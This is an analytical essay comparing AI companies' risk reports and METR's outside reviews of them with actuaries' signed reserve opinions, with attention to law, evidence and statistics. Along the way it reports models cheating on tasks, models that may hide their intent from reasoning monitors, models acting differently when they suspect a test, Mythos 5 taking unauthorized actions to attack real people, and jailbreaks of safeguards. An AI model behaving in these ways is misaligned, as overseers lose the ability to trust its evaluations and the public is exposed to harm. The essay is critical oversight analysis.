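Anthropic's February report repeats a smaller forecast that outsiders could score sooner. In 2025 the company predicted that highly effective, publicly known ways of getting past its classifiers on any dangerous question would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it had learned of none since the previous May, so the forecast looked cautious. But the forecast covered only people who would defeat the classifiers, and it overlooked another route to disaster, because during most of that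 period thousands of contractors were talking to models that had no classifiers running.

### "Low" at other companies

Other developers also rate risks in words, but they can reach the same rating by different reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's models as "generally posing a low risk" of enabling malicious use. xAI had found that Grok 4 significantly exceeded human experts in biology capabilities, and it based the low rating on existing international controls against the spread of weapons. Anthropic's rating for similar weapons depends heavily on its own classifiers. A reader who sees "low" in both documents can't tell whether the two companies think the risks are equal.

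Developers have often left out the reasoning altogether. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 critique, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why strong test results indicated safety. Anthropic's August report is a clear improvement because critics could go through it claim by claim and say where they disagreed. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

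### Words or numbers?

Anthropic says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk", but most of their conclusions are in words rather than numbers. There are reasonable arguments for this. The company wrote in February that it did not "have consensus on a specific likelihood" for automated research, and a single percentage would have hidden this. People also tend to repeat a number without its caveats. Insurers raised a similar objection in 2002 to publishing actuaries' estimates, although those estimates were based on years of data. It is even less clear whether the evidence on AI catastrophes can support any number.

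But a word can hide as much disagreement as a number does, because two people can agree that a risk is "low" while one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. As thezvi complains, Anthropic's ratings have no strict definitions, which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". Numbers also let a reader compare a risk with the cost of preventing it. The February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. For a catastrophe of that size, a chance of 1 in 50 per decade means an expected loss of $32 billion a year, and a chance of 1 in 20,000 per decade means $80 million a year. Both chances might be called "low", but they would justify very different spending on prevention.

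Developers could keep using words such as "low" but define them numerically. "Low" might mean that the annual chance of a specified harm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and "very low" that it is below 1 in 10,000. Employees who disagreed could each give a figure, and the company could publish the spread. If Anthropic had done this in February, readers in August would have had some idea of how much its estimate had changed.

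## Who vouches for AI risk estimates today?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy, decide whether a risk report is good enough. Before approving it, they read criticism of the draft from colleagues and usually from a few trusted outsiders. Under the policy, the two also make "the ultimate determination" on plans to build or release models.

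In insurance terms, the two executives do the job of the managers who choose the carried reserve. Nobody inside the company does the actuary's job of giving a separate, signed judgment on their estimate. The executives need no qualification in risk assessment, and they don't have to sign a statement that the estimate is reasonable.

### The board, the Trust and outside reviewers

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report after the executives have approved it. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if "marginal" risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, as it would if Anthropic argued that a dangerous model was acceptable because competitors'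 models were just as dangerous.

A second check makes sense here, since every developer could make the same argument about the others. But executives who rate the absolute risk as low don't need the argument, so the check wouldn't happen even if their rating was too optimistic.

A report must have external review only if it meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The public version must also leave out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model just short of the threshold therefore needs no outside reviewer. The board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted even if the executives disagree, but the policy gives them no similar power over the harder judgment of whether a model has crossed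 the threshold.

Anthropic says the Trust has been able to request an external review of any risk report since April 2026. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR still reviewed two parts of that report, and published its findings nearly ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. In a compulsory review, Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days.

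The policy requires reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. On paper, this is stricter than the American rule for actuaries, who can work for the insurer. However, the policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. HIH's actuary got 70% of his work from the insurer, so a standard based on that example might not have ruled him out.

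Anthropic's staff provide another check. At least 200 must receive the complete report, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. In February the policy still required Anthropic to share the complete report with all staff who had regular security clearance. Even so, the list of people who could avoid the bioweapon filters omitted 50,000 contractors, and this was not corrected until August.

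A correction of that kind can wait for the next risk report. But if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The two executives who approve the reports also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments, although people could easily think they were binding. Frequent revision makes sense while everyone is still learning how to assess these risks. But an actuary who finds a standard inconvenient has to follow it or depart from it openly, and can't ask the insurer's board for a new one.

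### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The group's recommendation is a little like an actuary's opinion, but OpenAI did not promise to tell the public when the chief executive overrules it.

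Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, if a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, an internal governance body must find the model's safety case adequate before general release. The framework doesn't name an executive who is responsible for that finding.

Both companies keep discretion over outside testing. OpenAI, for example, commits to outside testing only where it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and the testing is available and feasible. Anthropic has gone furthest of the three developers in defining when an outsider must judge the risk assessment itself.

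### How METR grades a risk report

METR, a non-profit, has published the most detailed outside reviews of these reports. It splits a report into its main claims, and for each one it grades how clearly and completely the company has presented the evidence and how well the reasoning supports the claim. It then states whether it agrees. In its 2026 reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, METR used these grades:

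| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | No problems, or minor ones that are unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion |
| Significant issue(s) | A problem that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion |
| Critical issue(s) | A problem severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion |

In the 2025 pilot, METR called the middle grade "non-critical". It gave no critical grades in that review or in the two that followed.

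The grades depend on whether the conclusion holds, so a company can argue badly and still avoid a "critical" grade if METR has other reasons to believe the conclusion. Similarly, an actuary's opinion covers the reserve and not management's reasons for choosing it. A reader who sees only that METR "agrees" could mistake this for approval of the company's argument.

### The first two reviews: sabotage

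METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic (2025) described the exercise as a pilot of "a potential future accountability process". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of these models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. A model that is penalized for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and people who monitor the reasoning would then see nothing wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found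 that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This is good evidence that an outsider's questions can improve a risk report. METR's earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. But METR had limited ways to check the company's answers. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers but had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with them. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models had scaled up. Actuaries rely on their clients' data too, but an insurer's auditor tests at least some of it.

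METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. The table gives METR's verdicts on the four general claims in Anthropic's argument.

| Anthropic's claim | Grade for reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
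| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

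Finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR accepted that Anthropic had searched and found nothing, but was unsure whether the search would have found such goals if the model had them.

One reason was evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. METR expected that the model could recognize Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and wanted to know how often it did so and whether it then behaved differently. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. While measuring the models' capabilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way in both models.

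These doubts affected METR's view of the eight pathways to catastrophe. It agreed outright that five contributed little risk, and "mostly" agreed about the other three: quietly doing poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. Anthropic's case on those three relied on the alignment assessment. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

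METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That experience is useful evidence about misbehaviour that shows up quickly, but much weaker evidence about sabotage, because a competent saboteur would try not to cause an incident so early.

### A survey with no answer below 50%

METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), was more critical. It covered the February report's argument about AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

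Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. On the crucial question, whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

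At first, three of the 16 employees answered that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, because one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it. The correct result after the follow-up was 15 negative answers and one unknown.

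METR read only summaries of these follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the procedure was biased even if everyone behaved well, because Anthropic followed up selectively with employees whose answers implied more risk. Some who first answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, and their mistakes were less likely to be found. The survey's wording may have biased answers toward lower risk too. Employees knew the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

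METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. Alternatively, employees could write in any percentage. These changes would have taken little effort, and Anthropic could have made them before the first survey.

The argument had problems beyond the survey. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction, and that this might accelerate progress enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR did not review the report's separate sections on chemical and biological weapons.

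METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had substantially automated any relevant field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. Anthropic's private evidence helped, but not enough to change that.

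Some of this evidence didn't exist in February, and an actuary's opinion is judged only on what was knowable on the day of signing. By that standard, the executives approved a rating that was probably right, but on evidence that an informed outsider found inadequate. They may have had reasons for confidence that METR never saw, but if so, the report should have given those reasons or at least mentioned that they existed.

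Reviews also go out of date quickly. METR started this one on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. By contrast, an opinion on an insurer's reserves is still useful when it arrives two months after the accounts close, because claims take years to settle.

### Control over what reviewers publish

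Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the March and May reviews, as well as the right to remove confidential information. It didn't use the veto. METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR described the veto as a feature of the pilot stage and wanted later agreements to allow only redactions.

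An unused veto can still affect a review, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to get the rest published. The harsh review in May suggests that METR didn't soften much. An American insurer has no veto over its actuary's opinion. It can replace the actuary, but must then tell the regulator about any disagreements between them.

The veto lasted into the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms and relied entirely on the private version of the August report. Anthropic reviewed their text and made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during that review. They expected different terms in future.

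Two weeks later, METR described narrower rights for its review of the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The policy allows reviewers similar freedom in a compulsory review. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

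METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

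One difference between the public and private versions of the August report has come out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

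Both versions can be accurate, just as an insurer's reserve can be "reasonable" when it is barely inside the actuary's range. But the law requires that an insurance regulator receive the actuary's range and point estimate every year, whereas METR saw Anthropic's private estimate because Anthropic chose to share it.

METR also depends on developers for access to their models. It assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026), so it had no fee to lose by displeasing Anthropic. But Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text, and could refuse access next time. An insurer has to file an actuary's opinion, so it can't do without an actuary in the same way.

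METR had more independence in a pilot with four developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of grading a case that each company had written. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. This is closer to what an actuary does, because METR made its own estimate. The main difference is that no regulator receives the private report.

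### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI in Europe, California and New York build on company policies like Anthropic's, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The laws share the policies' basic design, in which the developer assesses its own risk.

**The European Union.** Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that follows it sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The company must also assign responsibility for those risks internally, but no named person has to sign the report.

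The code generally requires qualified, independent evaluators to test the model. A company can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The evaluators don't have to give an opinion on the company's overall judgment of the risk. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined.

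Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for, among other things, intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue is above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally. Nobody has to sign these documents. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved,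 but they don't have to involve any.

A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can cost such a developer up to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This exemption resembles the protection that actuaries have when a reasonable forecast proves wrong. But actuaries have written standards that help a court decide what was reasonable, and AI developers have none. For example, Anthropic omitted 50,000 contractors from its February report, apparently through a good-faith oversight. A court would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have checked, and it would have no agreed procedure to compare against.

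SB 53 includes a duty to follow a published framework. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in that policy would not necessarily break the law.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and requires neither a signature nor an outside assessment. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services. That department regulates insurers, so it already receives signed opinions from their actuaries and has staff who know how to read them.

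The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's share offering in November raised about 81,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Listed companies face a greater risk from shareholders, who can sue over misleading statements that affected the share price. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must also personally certify its quarterly and annual reports to investors, but these certifications don't cover a risk report that the company publishes separately.

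### Comparison with the actuarial opinion

The penalties in all three AI laws fall on companies. An individual who approves a careless estimate may be fired, but has no professional licence or membership to lose.

| Arrangement | Named signer | Qualification | Binding standard | Discipline | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US actuarial opinion | The appointed actuary | Exams, supervised experience and continuing education | Actuarial Standards of Practice | The profession can reprimand, suspend or expel the actuary | Notify the board within five business days of determining that the opinion was in error |
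| Anthropic's risk reports | None, but the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | None | The company's own policy, which it can revise | Internal only | No fixed deadline, usually in the next report |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | None required, though some reviews name their authors | No professional credential, but Anthropic's policy requires expertise for compulsory reviews | None | Loss of reputation or future access | None, though METR has published updated reviews |
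| EU AI Act and code of practice | None | Outside evaluators must be suitably qualified | The act binds developers, but the code is voluntary | Company fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Update the model report if the safety case is materially undermined |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | The developer's own published framework | Company penalties of up to $1 million per violation | None specific to a wrong estimate, but developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
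| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | None | None | The developer's own published framework | Company penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | None specific to a wrong estimate, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours |

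## Is there enough evidence for anyone to sign an estimate of catastrophic AI risk?

In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, although it found the company's evidence inadequate. Someone who had to sign that rating would have needed better evidence. For some risks that evidence may not exist, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen.

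Actuaries sometimes lack good data too. They sign opinions for insurers that have just begun to sell a new kind of policy, and for insurers that still owe money on asbestos claims from illnesses that take decades to appear. They can do this because they judge only whether the reserve is reasonable, and can give a qualified opinion or decline to give one when the evidence is too thin. With the same options, someone assessing AI risk would never have to claim to know more than they did.

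That is a serious argument for letting people sign AI risk estimates now. Its strength depends on how well actuaries and modellers have done when they had little data.

### How the asbestos estimates fared

Builders and manufacturers once used asbestos widely as fireproofing, and workers who breathed its fibres could develop cancer decades later. They sued the companies responsible, and the companies' insurers had to pay under policies sold mostly before the mid-1980s.

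In 1997 the rating agency A.M. Best expected asbestos claims to cost US insurers $40 billion, after deducting reinsurance. It had raised this estimate to $65 billion by May 2001 (Insurance Journal, *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses*, 2001) and raised it again to $75 billion in December 2009 (Altonji, *Asbestos and Pollution*, 2010). It added $10 billion three years later (Claims Journal, 2012) and then another $15 billion, which brought the total to $100 billion (Carrier Management, 2016). Over the same period, however, A.M. Best cut its estimate for pollution claims from $56 billion to $42 billion, and later raised it slightly.

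Consulting actuaries did little better on asbestos. Biggs (2010), in *Impact of Current Tort Environment on Asbestos Reserves*, compares the estimates two firms published in 2001, $55–65 billion from Tillinghast and $65–75 billion from Milliman. A.M. Best's figure is now a third above the top of Milliman's range.

The actuaries had understood the disease fairly well. From 1999 to 2006, doctors diagnosed between 3,000 and 3,200 Americans a year with mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos. The lawsuits were much harder to predict. Dozens of asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, so lawyers looked for other companies to sue, including owners of buildings where people had breathed the fibres. According to slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2010), Milliman had assumed in 2001 that claims against these other companies would be insignificant. Milliman kept its estimate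 of the total cost at $275 billion but raised the US insurers' share from $70 billion to $85 billion.

Experts still disagreed in 2010. A third firm, Bates White, estimated less than $65 billion, partly because it expected trusts set up by the bankrupt manufacturers to take over some of the payments. Biggs, who worked for a competitor, replied that this wasn't happening. Insurers had already paid about $45 billion, so Bates White's estimate left less than $20 billion to pay, compared with about $40 billion under Milliman's.

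Despite all this, the reserves have nearly caught up. A.M. Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* (2025) keeps the estimate at $100 billion, and insurers have paid or set aside all but about $3 billion of it. They had time to catch up because the claims arrived over decades. (They may not have finished, since the new losses they recorded for asbestos rose 37% in 2024.)

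The asbestos case shows that a profession can keep signing estimates through a long series of bad ones, as long as claims arrive slowly enough for its members to correct them. An AI developer that underestimated the risk of a catastrophe might get no chance to correct its estimate.

### How catastrophe models fared

Hurricanes are a closer comparison because all the losses can occur in a day. Insurers estimate these losses with catastrophe models, which simulate many thousands of possible years. For each simulated storm, the model calculates the wind at every insured building, the damage, and the insurer's share of the cost. If losses exceed $500 million in 1% of the simulated years, $500 million is the insurer's "1-in-100-year" loss. Under a separate standard for this work, No. 38, actuaries may rely on a model that other specialists built, but they have to understand its basic workings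 and decide whether it suits the purpose.

The models have had notable successes and failures. Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall in Florida in 1992, one modelling firm told insurers that the storm could cost them more than $13 billion. Many insurers didn't believe it, but they ended up paying about $15.5 billion. But early estimates for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were far below the roughly $41 billion that insurers paid, partly because modellers had not properly allowed for the failure of New Orleans's levees.

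Modellers can check many parts of a catastrophe model against new measurements of wind and damage from every storm, so a modeller who has overestimated the strength of Florida's roofs will find out fairly soon. Nobody can check the 1-in-100-year loss this way, and Katrina was so costly because of something outside the well-tested parts.

A signed estimate of AI risk would also go further legally than a reserve opinion, because it would cover harm that hasn't begun. A reserve opinion covers events that have already happened, so the actuary who signs one for a Florida insurer isn't vouching for next year's hurricanes. Insurers use catastrophe models mainly to set prices, buy reinsurance and decide how much capital to hold.

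### What would count as a reasonable estimate?

AI risk analysts could copy the catastrophe modellers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend setting out each path from a hazard to the harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of every step. They propose that developers do this work, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

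They also point out that developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, which are inputs to a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself. For instance, a model's score on a biology test doesn't measure how many people want to make a weapon or how often they would be caught. A hurricane modeller can fill such gaps with the physics of wind and more than a century of storm records. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that AI has little historical data, and that developers can't work out how a system will behave from its design, because its inner workings come from training rather than being specified by hand.

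The actuary's test of reasonableness depends on broad agreement among colleagues about methods. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus in this field and attribute this to the speed of technical change. They add that some safety practices AI companies are adopting conflict with established risk management.

Without such agreement, the range of reasonable estimates can become too wide to be useful. In the asbestos dispute, the experts' figures for unpaid claims differed by a factor of about two. The top of Anthropic's range for a catastrophe from novel bioweapons is 400 times the bottom. If a signer accepted every figure in that range as reasonable, management could pick almost any number and still pass.

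A qualified opinion wouldn't solve the problem. An actuary can exclude a car insurer's few old asbestos policies from an opinion and still say something useful about the rest, but an opinion on an AI company that excluded undetected misalignment might leave out most of the risk. "No opinion" would be more honest, and the public would at least learn that an expert had looked at the evidence and couldn't support the company's rating.

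### How many quiet years would it take?

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and every year is independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is 0.99ⁿ. After 299 years it is 4.95%, just under one in twenty. An observer who had seen 299 quiet years could therefore reject an annual risk of 1% or more at the usual 95% level of confidence. In general, ruling out an annual risk *p* takes

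n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

years, rounded up, which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Annual risk to rule out | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

The last row is the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case. At the other extreme, the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would, on their own, rule out only annual risks above 53%.

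Insurance regulators get evidence much faster. Brandt and colleagues could check 1,002 reserve opinions from a single year. Because of shared errors, those might count as only about ten independent results, but at ten a year, regulators would still have 299 within 30 years.

There are far fewer leading AI developers. If five of them each went a year without causing a catastrophe, that would provide five quiet years of evidence, so collecting 299 would take 60 years. Publishing risk reports every quarter wouldn't speed this up because each report would cover only a quarter of a year's risk.

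The five developers wouldn't be independent either. They train similar systems in similar ways, hire from one another and use many of the same tests, so a method that fails at one may be failing at all of them. With a correlation of 0.5, five developers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones under the formula used earlier for insurers' errors. That would increase the 60 years to about 180, though the formula is a rough guide at best for rare events.

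There is some direct evidence that different companies' models share weaknesses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines Mythos 5's unauthorized actions during the July test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), when the model tried to tamper with software in order to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but tests of other companies' models produced similar results.

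Successive years also aren't independent, but for a different reason. If a developer keeps the same model, a hidden flaw that did no harm this year will still be there next year. If it replaces the model, as the leading companies do every few months, this year's record partly describes a system nobody uses any more.

### Testing the parts instead

Nobody proposes to wait 2,995 years, and engineers don't assess reactors that way. They test the parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails at most 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together at most 0.1% of the time. It takes 29 tests without a failure to show that one safeguard fails less than 10% of the time, so 87 tests could replace the 2,995 years. (Confidence in the combined figure falls to about 85%, because any of the three results might be a fluke.)

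This is the best reason to think that someone could responsibly sign an estimate, but it depends almost entirely on the three safeguards being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has an ability that would defeat all three at once. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% that the 87 tests seemed to support.

More tests on the same model wouldn't necessarily reveal such an ability, because if the model is hiding it, the thousandth test will show no more sign of it than the first.

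### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness makes that possibility harder to dismiss. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Chow (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

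Tests can understate risk if a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well in 3,000 test runs, a signer could conclude that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of such runs. But if it suspected a test in 96% of them, only the other 120 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't. Those 120 runs can rule out only a rate above 2.5%, which is 25 times higher.

That is a pessimistic assumption, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that suspicion did change its behavior. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema reasonably complains,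 Anthropic gave little idea of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a signer who had relied on how Fable 5.1 responded to tests would have been wrong about its immediate successor.

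OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

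So evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. This only partly helps someone signing a risk estimate. An actuary who knows that a court backlog has slowed payments can adjust the estimate upwards, but a signer who doesn't know whether a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is can only widen the range.

### Claims that someone could score within a year

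Some claims about AI are much easier to check than the chance of a catastrophe. One, suggested by OpenAI's finding, is a prediction of how often a model will ignore a restriction in real use. A signer could make this prediction from test results before the model's release and compare it with the records six months later. OpenAI already has most of what this would take. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring in training and in use, and audits in which people try to make a model misbehave. The company has also begun to track the gap between tests and real use.

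Safeguards are also a good subject for signed forecasts. AISI looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a British government announcement, notes that the time AISI needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. A signer could forecast that AISI will need at least ten hours to break the next model, and would know within weeks whether the forecast was right.

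Forecasts of capability can also be checked quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems, which is enough data to project a trend and check it against the next few models.

In May 2026 AISI published a forecast about how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor were weakening, as AISI had forecast, and that some were weakening faster than it had anticipated. An actuary would call that adverse development and ask what it implied for the other estimates.

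A year of such claims could expose a careless signer. Suppose a signer makes 20 independent claims and gives each a 10% chance of proving wrong. About two should fail. If six or more fail, the signer was either overconfident or very unlucky, since the chance of that is only about 1% if the estimates are right. This method is useless for tiny probabilities. If a signer puts the risk at 0.1% on each of 20 claims and none fail, that is little evidence for the estimate, because there would be a 12% chance of no failures even if the true risk were 10%.

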